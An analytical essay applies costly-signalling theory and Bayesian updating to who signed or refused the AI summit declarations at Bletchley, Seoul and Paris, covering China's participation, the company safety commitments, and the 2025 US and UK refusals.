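Governments can make their intentions more believable by doing something that an insincere government would not copy because it would lose too much. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to do this. A leader can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by creating a penalty for failing to follow through, such as anger from voters who heard the promise. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, and they never bluff with either kind of signal.

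A government could sink costs in AI governance by building an institute to test models before asking others to share the work. It could tie its hands by telling its parliament that it will publish accident reports by a certain date. Signing a declaration does little of either. The officials' time and the flights are sunk costs, but they are small, and an insincere government can bear them as easily as a sincere one.

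Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, modelled how large the cost of joining an institution must be to separate reliable states from unreliable ones. Suppose continued cooperation is worth 6 to a reliable state and 2 to an unreliable one. Cheating a partner is worth 9, but the institution imposes a penalty of 5, which leaves 4. The reliable state therefore cooperates and the unreliable one cheats. If joining is free, both join, and their partners can't tell them apart because states with different intentions are sending the same signal, which is called pooling. If joining costs 5, the reliable state still gains 1 and joins, while the unreliable state would lose 1 and stays out. At a cost of 7, neither joins.

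The summit declarations have neither an entry fee nor a formal penalty. In this example, an entry fee alone would not be enough, because without the penalty even the reliable state would get 9 from cheating and only 6 from cooperating. Penalties in real institutions are often too weak. Martin cites research finding that members of military alliances broke their commitments in about a quarter of cases when war came.

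Experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) found that most kinds of low-cost signal were no more credible than free ones, while high-cost signals were clearly more credible. The exception among low-cost signals was a cost that the sender can recover by following through. A government might, for example, pay a deposit into a joint fund and get it back when it files its accident reports. Political leaders seem to consider costs too. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon) reports a survey experiment in which both of Fearon's signals affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged another country's resolve. Judging resolve in a conflict differs from judging whether a country will help test AI models, so the result may not fully apply to AI governance.

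### Updating on a signature and on a refusal

When signing has no real consequences for a state, a signature can be nearly uninformative while a refusal of the same text is quite informative. Suppose half of 200 states are committed to a joint project, and that a committed state signs with probability 0.95 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.85. A signature then raises the probability that a state is committed from 50% to about 53%, while a refusal lowers it to 25%.

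| | Committed | Uncommitted | Share committed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs | 95 | 85 | 0.53 |
| Refuses | 5 | 15 | 0.25 |

Before the summit, an observer who knew these numbers would give any state a 0.5 chance of being committed. A signature raises that estimate only to 95/180, or about 0.53, while a refusal lowers it to 5/20, or 0.25. A refusal changes the estimate more because it is rarer, and the average estimate after the summit, weighted by how many states sign and refuse, has to equal the estimate before it. If committed and uncommitted states signed with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the gap between the two would be the same, but a signature or a refusal would change the estimate by only 0.05.

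One refusal can outweigh many signatures. A signature multiplies the odds that a state is committed by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, while a refusal divides them by 3. If each decision were independent, a state that refused once would need ten signatures to return to its original odds. In practice, repeated signatures should count for even less, because a ministry that signed last year will often sign again out of habit.

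How much a refusal reveals depends on how much more often uncommitted states refuse than committed ones, not just on how rare refusals are. If committed states signed with probability 0.91 and uncommitted ones with 0.89, one state in ten would still refuse, but refusing would lower the estimated probability that a state is committed only from 0.5 to 0.45. The effect of a refusal also depends on what others already know about the state. In the original example, a government that everyone considers 95 percent likely to be committed would still be considered 86 percent likely after refusing.

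Refusal is also uncommon, which limits how much observers learn overall. An observer who guessed that every signer was committed and every refuser was not would classify 110 of the 200 states correctly, compared with 100 by tossing a coin.

### Refusals for opposite reasons

The example assumes that uncommitted states are more likely to refuse. But a government that wants strict rules may refuse a declaration because it is too weak, while another may refuse the same text because it rejects international governance of AI altogether. The list of signatories doesn't distinguish between these two refusals.

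Suppose ten more of the committed states refuse because the text is too weak for them. The refusers then include 15 committed and 15 uncommitted states, and the signers include 85 of each. An observer can no longer learn anything about a state's commitment from whether it signed. If another ten committed states refuse, refusal becomes a mild sign of commitment, since 25 of the 40 refusers are committed.

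Governments can explain their refusals, but an explanation may be cheap talk too. Suppose all 15 of the original committed refusers call the text too weak. If the 15 uncommitted refusers openly reject governance, observers can tell the two groups apart. If they all give the same flattering explanation instead, observers' belief that a given refuser is committed stays at 0.5. If only five of them do, a state that calls the text too weak has a 0.75 chance of being committed.

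Observers have more reason to believe an explanation that could harm the government giving it. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even private diplomatic statements can change how states see each other's intentions, because states react to perceived hostility. A government that openly rejects joint rules may lose influence and goodwill among those who want them, so it has little reason to feign opposition unless it expects to gain at home. A government that calls a text too weak does not run this risk, so to be convincing it would need to have argued for stronger wording in the negotiations, or to sign a stronger text if offered one.

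A public refusal also creates less common knowledge when other states disagree about the reasons for it. If Norway thinks a state refused because the text was weak, and Japan suspects hostility, they will expect different things from that state.

### Why a soft agreement can still matter

Lawyers call agreements of this kind "soft law", and many think the sceptics underrate it. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) count non-binding promises that "create expectations about future conduct" as soft law. A state that fails to meet those expectations can damage its reputation, which makes later agreements harder to get, or provoke other states to retaliate. These consequences are less severe than those of breaking a treaty.

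Even a modest cost could make a signature more informative by discouraging uncommitted states from signing. If the chance that an uncommitted state signs fell from 0.85 to 0.60, the estimated probability that a state is committed would rise from 0.5 to 0.61 after a signature and fall from 0.5 to 0.11 after a refusal.

States that fully intend to cooperate may still prefer a non-binding text, so choosing one isn't proof of bad faith. Guzman and Meyer point out that when a state loses its reputation or suffers retaliation for breaking a commitment, its partners don't gain a matching amount. Stronger penalties therefore prevent some violations but make the remaining ones more damaging to the group as a whole.

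SALT II is one of their examples of the grey area between law and politics. The United States never ratified it, and the Reagan administration said in 1982 that it would not try to. Yet both superpowers voluntarily followed its rules for several years, each on condition that the other did. Their compliance is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks because, as Downs and colleagues noted, the treaty's limits were compatible with what both sides planned to build. The treaty does show how a precise text helps states hold each other to account. In 1985, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating its ban on testing a second new type of long-range missile.

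An equally specific accusation would be difficult to make under most of the summit declarations. Some scholars, including Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal in 2000, treat an agreement as soft if it is non-binding or if its obligations are imprecise. By that standard, the New Delhi text is softer than the Bletchley one. A signatory risks little of its reputation if nobody can tell whether it has broken its promise.

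Domestic audiences may be better placed than foreign governments to make a government explain its actions. An opposition party or a newspaper can ask why a minister signed a declaration on AI safety and then cut the budget for it. Such scrutiny would tie the government's hands in Fearon's sense, but only if enough voters noticed the signature and cared about it. A refusal can also tie a leader's hands, because a leader who wins applause at home for rejecting one declaration may find it awkward to join the next.

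Soft agreements can also affect later bargaining. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) explains that states use them to reach agreement quickly, avoid ratification and keep the freedom to change the terms. States use them even when much is at stake, as in the agreement that ended the Cuban missile crisis. Lipson also thought that states value informal promises because they are less visible and more ambiguous than treaties. Summit declarations are ambiguous but highly visible, so governments get the publicity of a pledge while keeping much of the freedom to interpret it.

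Non-binding agreements can help rules develop. Meyer (2009), in *Soft Law as Delegation*, argued that they make it easier for a state with a strong interest in the rules to depart from them and try something different. Under a treaty, each party can hold up an amendment. Under a non-binding agreement, however, states with less at stake lose some of their say over how the rules change. An early text can also save work in later negotiations. The Paris statement, for example, kept the earlier summits' limit to civil uses of AI.

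## Case record: Bletchley 2023 and Seoul 2024

The United States and China were among the 28 countries that, together with the European Union, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The declaration warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it committed governments to very little. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, called it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China had signed.

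Most of the Bletchley Declaration's general concerns were familiar. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) notes that fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight had all appeared in earlier agreements, such as the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. China's support for these ideas was already known because it belongs to the G20, which had endorsed the OECD principles. The declaration stood out for its attention to frontier AI, including the danger that developers might not fully understand or control their models, so China's signature was most informative on that subject.

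### What the Bletchley text promised

Some sentences in the declaration led others to expect something of the signatories, but nearly all of them came with a way out.

| Subject | What governments said | What they left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings | They "look forward to meeting again in 2024" | Who would attend, and whether they would sign anything |
| Frontier risks | They will cooperate to identify and understand them | Whether to act, which they will do "as appropriate" |
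| National policy | They will build policies based on risk | How, since approaches may differ with "national circumstances" and laws |
| Research | They will support an "internationally inclusive network" | Its members, budget and starting date |

The only item in the declaration with a date is the next meeting, which was easy to promise. The UK government named South Korea and France as the next hosts in its summary of the summit, published on 2 November. Governments met in Seoul the following May as planned, but the declaration probably deserves little credit for that.

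The UK government's copy of the declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. A signatory could attend every summit, read all the research and change none of its policies without clearly breaking its word. The declaration therefore gave other governments reason to expect more talks and some shared science, but little reason to expect joint rules.

Bletchley did lead to some joint scientific work. All the countries there welcomed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. The declaration left out more demanding ideas. For example, some participants suggested that governments might presume certain models to be dangerous until proven safe, but the British summary lists this only as a subject for later discussion.

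### How China came to be on the list

The British government first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", which seemed to rule China out. In August 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark told The National (2023) that leaving China out could make matters worse, because Beijing might take it as a sign that the West wanted to use AI as a weapon against it.

In September, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China. The timing was awkward because news had emerged a week earlier that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied (HuffPost UK, *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*). Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations.

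The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" the exact nature of China's participation, according to a copy of the article on Today in the Markets. The state-run China Daily (2023) had already objected to the suggestion that China would take part only "in some capacity". It blamed Washington and called it "ludicrous" that a Chinese delegation might have to wait while "like-minded" countries made the decisions.

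Dowden announced on 26 October that China had accepted its invitation to the summit, though he would not guarantee that it would attend (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023). By then the former prime minister Liz Truss had asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit (HuffPost UK, *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*). Other critics spoke of appeasement (Forrest and Devlin, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, 2023).

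Chinese commentators were just as certain that China's presence mattered greatly. In *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance*, Shen Yi, an academic at Fudan University, told the Global Times that the summit might lose all its significance if China stayed away. A state newspaper had an obvious reason to print that. But Shen's view was compatible with Truss's, because China's participation could make the summit look far more important without indicating what China would do next.

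The political burden fell mainly on Sunak, who had to defend the invitation against members of his own party. In signalling theory, the British invitation was probably a costlier signal than the Chinese signature. It showed that Sunak was willing to accept political harm at home to have China in the talks. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, still described the decision as "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

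China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, who called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology open source. Chinese officials attended on both days, but the hosts left them out of a meeting on safety and security risks, according to the South China Morning Post.

The UK government published a separate text from the second day as *Safety Testing* (2023). In it, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with several AI companies, supported testing new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. The governments also planned to share results where they could do so securely. China was not one of the ten. The text described a much more definite joint effort than the declaration did, and far fewer governments endorsed it.

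Some observers confused the two. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that Britain had persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign the commitment on testing models before release. None of the four is on the published list for that commitment. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had advised the British on the summit and took part in its final closed session. A published list can create common knowledge only among people who read it correctly, and if someone that close to the summit could make this mistake, a ministry on another continent could easily have made it too.

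### The Seoul texts and who signed them

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced several documents. One succeeded the broad Bletchley declaration, another succeeded the narrower testing plan, and the companies now had their own text.

| Text | Date | On the list | Chinese name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Chinese government |
| Bletchley testing statement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with companies | None |
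| Seoul Declaration, with an annex on safety science | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Zhipu AI |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | None |

The leaders met online on 21 May. Their declaration supports cooperation between AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models and study their risks. The annex, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), refers directly to the Bletchley testing statement, and both name the same governments. Governments could be listed without attending, as Australia was; it took part "only in the outcome document", according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*.

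Reports differ on why China was missing from this group. Nam's *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (The Korea Times, 2024) reported that the hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session. An Associated Press report, published by Michigan Public as *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024), quoted the South Korean presidential office as saying that China "doesn't plan to participate", which sounds more like a choice. But China isn't on the office's list of invited leaders in the same report. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also states that China was invited only to the ministers' meeting.

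China almost certainly did not refuse the leaders' declaration, because nobody had asked it to join. It might well have refused if asked, since the declaration calls on governments to "protect and promote democratic values", wording that does not appear in the Bletchley text.

The ministers' statement is different because Chinese officials attended the meeting. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, the UK government wrote that China took part in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", but did not list it among the signatories. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024), in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation*, named 19 governments as the main participants. All of them except China adopted the statement.

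The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote in *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* that Chinese representatives signed the ministerial statement. The statement's opening paragraph contradicts this, as do the British and Japanese lists. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported on the day that China was present but not part of the agreement. The foundation may have been thinking of the Chinese company that signed the separate commitments.

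This is the closest thing to a Chinese refusal at the first two summits. We can confidently call it a refusal only if we know the hosts offered China a place on the list, and neither the British nor the Japanese account establishes that. The newsletter Trivium China used the headline *China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), which describes the outcome but not who decided it.

It is unclear why China did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement. The text leaves out the leaders' phrase about democratic values, so that phrase can't have been the obstacle. It goes further than the Bletchley Declaration on practical cooperation, with plans to share test data and develop common testing guidelines through safety institutes. China may have objected to those plans, or to its exclusion from the leaders' session the day before.

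China was absent from the list of signatories but still had something to contribute. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, spoke at the ministers' session and urged governments to reaffirm the Bletchley Declaration. He told them that a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks. A government that wanted to work with China on testing could have found partners there.

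The Japanese account does not list Brazil or Ireland, the other two Bletchley countries missing from the ministers' statement, among the main participants, but it also omits nine governments that adopted the statement, including Italy and Kenya. The UK government expected 30 countries at the session, according to its *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2024). The 27 signatories plus Brazil, China and Ireland would make 30, but the programme does not name the countries, so this may be a coincidence.

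### What observers concluded about future participation

Some commentators treated the fact that a second summit took place as good news. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Bletchley could have been a one-off and said the plans for future summits showed "a clear appetite for further cooperation". That was a reasonable inference about appetite for summits. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, 25 also joined the Seoul ministers' statement, so a government that signed once was very likely to sign again. But an observer who relied on this pattern would have wrongly expected China, whose Bletchley signature had attracted the most attention, to sign again.

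CSIS acknowledged that attendance and press coverage were down in Seoul but gave more weight to the safety institutes. Britain and the United States had announced theirs at the time of Bletchley, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had since followed. A state that sets up an institute spends money it cannot recover, so an institute is much stronger evidence than a signature that the state intends to take part in joint testing. The ten countries behind the testing plan had also stayed together from Bletchley to Seoul. However, the British summary of Bletchley referred to an "existing close partnership" among the plan's participants, so they probably would have cooperated to some extent without a text.

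Britain's press release overstated what ministers agreed to at the AI Seoul Summit. It described countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", meaning levels of danger at which they would consider a model's risks severe. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers "plan to collaborate" on identifying such thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France. The statement did name kinds of danger, such as a model that helps terrorists build chemical or biological weapons or one that evades human oversight, which gave later negotiators a more definite starting point than the Bletchley text.

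The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported that South Korea's presidential office thought continued contact could make it possible for China's leaders to take part in later summits. China's attendance in Seoul supported only the weaker expectation that it would keep coming to the talks. Its signing record did not support a stronger one, because it signed the main declaration at Bletchley but none of the government documents in Seoul.

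New Zealand, by contrast, adopted the Seoul ministers' statement five months before it was added to the Bletchley list on 23 October 2024. The Seoul list had already shown that New Zealand supported this kind of cooperation, so the later signature added little information.

### What the companies added

On the first day in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had been part of the Bletchley testing plan, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The seven newcomers included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. (A group of 14 companies also agreed to a Seoul AI Business Pledge, which was a separate and more general text.)

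The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* sets out the main promises. Each company would publish a safety framework, if it had not already, explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models, what level of risk it considers intolerable, and how it will keep risks below that level. The companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not do this. The frameworks were due before the French summit in early 2025.

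No government had promised anything as definite as the companies had. The ministers' proposals on thresholds had the same deadline, but they were a joint task, so no single country would clearly be at fault if nothing appeared. Each company had to publish its own document, and a journalist, a rival or a minister could check its website to see whether it had. A company that signed without meaning to follow through therefore risked some embarrassment on a known date, which made its promise slightly more credible than one it could break without consequence.

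A company could meet the deadline by publishing any framework, even a weak one, because each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government and others "as appropriate". Outsiders would also struggle to verify the promise to stop development, because they rarely know which models a company has considered and abandoned. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, hoped the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Bengio welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them.

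The Seoul commitments required little change from some signatories. Seven of the 16 companies had published safety policies before Bletchley. Anna Makanju, a vice-president at OpenAI, presented the commitments as a way to spread practices like the framework her company had adopted the year before. A signature was more informative from a company that still had to write a framework. Downs and colleagues raised the same problem about treaties that require little change from their members.

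The companies' list also made each promise visible to competitors. A developer may be willing to delay a dangerous model if its rivals would do the same, but not if they would use the delay to overtake it. Public commitments could make it easier for developers to expect such restraint from each other, but only if they agreed on what counts as dangerous, and there was little sign of that in Seoul. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked everyone he met there what safety meant to them and got a different answer each time.

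Zhipu's signature was especially easy to read too much into. It showed that a Chinese developer was willing to make the same public promises as American developers, the day before the Chinese government left its name off the ministers' statement. It could not commit Beijing to sharing test results or joining a network of institutes, and it did not represent other Chinese developers, none of which had signed at that point.

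That changed on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, had joined, bringing the list to 20. The original signatories had almost nine months to publish their frameworks. The newcomers signed just as the deadline arrived, so the deadline put much less pressure on them.

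## Case record: the American and British refusals in Paris, February 2025

On 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the summit's statement. Predictions based on who had signed in Seoul would have been wrong for three countries. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, although both had signed the main government texts at Bletchley and Seoul. China had signed none of the government texts in Seoul but signed this one, which surprised some observers, according to Hallam's (2025) report for the German broadcaster DW, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

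### What the statement left out

The "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", as published on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation. The practical measures are a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs.

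The platform was the most definite of these. The copy of the statement on Digital Watch, a website that follows digital policy, lists nine founding members, including France, India, Germany and Kenya. The other 49 countries signed the statement without founding its main project, so even here a signature was a poor guide to who would do the work.

The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories "commend" the earlier summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". The statement omits the Bletchley Declaration's concerns about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and its statement that developers of the most powerful models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. It also omits risk thresholds, though ministers in Seoul had hoped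 to have proposals for them ready by this summit. Knott pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that it doesn't even mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and which came out shortly before the summit.

The French hosts had wanted a different kind of event. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to *Leaked*, in the newsletter Transformer. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, by Caroli, explained that Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 from 30 countries at Bletchley, and that the larger size made agreement harder but helped France attract investment. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from a rhetoric of "AI safety" focused on existential threats.

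A government could therefore refuse to sign the Paris statement while still caring about the work begun at Bletchley, and could even refuse for that reason.

### From the leaked draft to the published list

In the week before the summit, the newsletter Transformer published a draft of the declaration, dated 30 January, and said American officials were unlikely to sign it. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". Bradley thought that signing would not be in the new administration's interests, and that if the United States declined, Britain should "strongly consider" declining too.

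The American objections became public on Monday 10 February, the first day of the summit. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told Politico that Britain "was in negotiations" and called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. President Macron's team had begun to play down the declaration. International Intrigue's *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance* interpreted this as a sign that the French no longer expected everyone to sign.

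JD Vance spoke on Tuesday morning. By 13:54 in London, the Press Association was reporting that Britain "is said to have followed the US" in not signing (carried by LBC as *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit*, 2025). Downing Street would not comment on "live" discussions. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the French presidency thought more countries could sign in the hours after the event. Macron said the same, but neither the United States nor Britain signed.

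The Press Association had reported the British explanation by 16:54, in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). For about three hours before that, the story in circulation was that Britain had followed Washington, and the British government had not yet offered a different explanation.

Reporters and researchers gave different totals for the signatories, mostly because they counted different things. The Press Association's 57 countries, plus the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission, match the 60 names on the Canadian copy. CSIS counted 61 and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counted 64. Digital Watch's copy has 73 entries, including the United Nations, the software company Hugging Face and several campaign groups. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Every version, however, left out the United States and Britain.

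Participants came from more than 100 countries and 58 countries are on the list of signatories, though some of the others may have had only researchers or companies there. Besides the United States and Britain, four Bletchley countries are absent: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process had refused to sign, but the list alone can't confirm this. Each of the four drew far less attention than the United States or Britain, so their absence probably had much less effect on what governments expected of each other.

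### Washington's objections

The United States "declined to set out its reasons", according to the Law Gazette. Observers had to infer them from press reports about the negotiations and from Vance's speech, which point to somewhat different objections.

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on Monday that the Americans had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations. CSIS said the Americans objected to too much multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Readers can compare most of these objections with the published text.

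| Reported objection | What the statement contains |
| --- | --- |
| Existential risk | Nothing |
| Environmental impact | Sustainability as a priority, and an observatory on AI's energy use |
| The United Nations | UN resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and a planned UN scientific panel |
| Inclusivity and diversity | "Inclusive" in the title, and passages on gender equality and linguistic diversity |
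| Excessive regulation, from Vance's speech | No use of the word "regulation", but a call for "coordination in international governance" |

The French seem to have conceded almost nothing in the last days before publication. The published wording is the same as in the leaked draft of 30 January, which already left out existential risk, apart from the number of participating countries and small changes of style. A version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February had a different sentence, about "mapping" existing AI governance, but it was gone by publication. If the reports were right, the Americans asked for specific deletions, did not get most of them, and refused to sign.

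Vance's speech is good evidence of what the administration thought about European regulation, but weaker evidence of why it refused to sign the Paris statement. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and said American AI must stay free of ideological bias. He cited the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR, but the Paris statement mentions neither.

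The speech may have affected how people remembered the statement. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, for instance, says the statement "called for regulation" to ensure a fair and safe rollout of AI, but the text never uses the word "regulation".

Vance was still open to some cooperation. He told the summit that "America wants to partner with all of you" and asked for international regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it. He also invited other countries to follow the American model.

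Other governments could interpret the American refusal in at least two ways. If Washington mainly disliked certain words, they could expect it to sign a text without them, but if it mainly wanted a public break with the European approach, changing the words would not have helped much. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration within a year, which fits the first interpretation better, but in February 2025 other governments had little evidence to decide between the two.

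### London's explanation

A British spokesperson told reporters that the government "agreed with much of the leader's declaration", but that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or do enough to address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

Both complaints fit the text. The passage on governance mostly recognises a need for dialogue and takes note of discussions elsewhere, and the statement never mentions national security. The statement was limited to civil uses of AI, but the Bletchley text had the same limit and still raised cyberattacks and misuse in biology, so the French could have done so too.

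Over the next five months, the government was asked repeatedly what it had wanted instead, and it never gave a specific answer in public:

- On 12 February, a member of the House of Lords asked in writing whether ministers would suggest any amendments. The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied on 26 February with the same two complaints and said nothing about amendments (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).
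- On 29 April, Baroness Kramer asked Vallance in the chamber which words the government had wanted to remove. He offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025)).
- On 24 July, Baroness Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, answered another peer by letter. She repeated the February explanation almost word for word.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with. The government's other remarks did not make this clearer. The minister responsible for AI said only that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). Downing Street said the text did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and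 security". "Security" suggested that Britain found the statement too weak, while "opportunity", the word Vance had used that morning, suggested an objection closer to the American one.

The commitments Britain made at the same summit are better evidence of its motives than its statements. It joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France leads with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the UN's telecommunications agency, and it signed a statement on cybersecurity. The Americans had reportedly wanted no mention of AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If Britain had simply been copying Washington, it would have had good reason to stay out of a coalition on AI's environmental impact that two UN agencies help lead.

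This makes pure imitation unlikely, though it doesn't show that Britain wanted stronger safety promises. The changes Kyle's team asked for while it was "in negotiations" would help show whether it did. Without them, the claim that the text was too weak is little evidence, because Britain could easily have made it whether or not it was true.

### Two refusals in one headline

The BBC's headline was "UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration", and City AM's was nearly the same. Semafor covered the two "snubs" alongside Vance's attack on European regulation in *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). Its headline used the term "AI safety declaration", although critics were complaining that the text contained almost nothing about safety. The Times reported, in an article reposted by Storyfa, that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington".

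Most of these reports included the British explanation further down, and the full BBC article showed that the British and American governments had said different things. But someone who read only the headline would have learned that two close allies had refused together, and would probably have assumed they had the same reason.

Specialists were generally better at distinguishing the two countries' reasons. CSIS wrote that they had "very different reasons" for refusing, and the Law Gazette said they had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement* (Carroll, 2025, Sky News) linked the British decision to worries about hackers, bioweapons and loss of control.

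The claim that the United States and Britain refused for the same reason also entered the academic literature. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that both countries objected to the mentions of "inclusive and sustainable" AI. That was the reported American objection, but Britain never gave it as a reason. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) did not assign a shared motive, but treated the two refusals together as a sign of how hard international alignment is.

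Even people who accepted that Britain had its own reasons for refusing disagreed about what they were. The trade body UKAI, which worried about constraints on industry, welcomed the refusal because it hoped for a more "pragmatic" approach to AI companies' energy needs and for close work with American partners. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, which favours stronger safety work, lists the same refusal among the hopeful signs for AI safety. These two views of where British policy was going can't both have been right.

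Observers could distinguish the American and British official positions within hours, but they could not tell how much of the British position to believe. The government's denials made this harder. A Downing Street spokesperson said, "This isn't about the US," and another statement, in City AM, said officials "were not aware of the US reasons or position". The second denial is difficult to accept because the American objections had been public since Monday and Kyle had been answering questions about them.

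Britain could also have both followed Washington and disliked a weak text. Bradley had recommended something like this combination before the summit. Britain may have had real doubts about the statement but been reluctant to embarrass Macron by refusing alone. In that case the American refusal made it easier for Britain to refuse, much as one person's decision to join a riot can bring in the next in Granovetter's model. The public evidence does not show whether Britain would have refused if the United States had signed.

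### The dispute over British credibility

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, said the government "risks undercutting its hard-won credibility as a world leader" in trustworthy AI (Full Fact, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025). Britain had founded the summit series, so its absence from the third main declaration looked worse than another country's would have.

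Full Fact also had a particular reason to regret the decision, because one of the few promises about risk in the Paris statement was to keep addressing threats to information integrity, which fact-checkers work on. People who worried mainly about the most capable models lost much less when Britain stayed out, because the signatories promised so little about those models.

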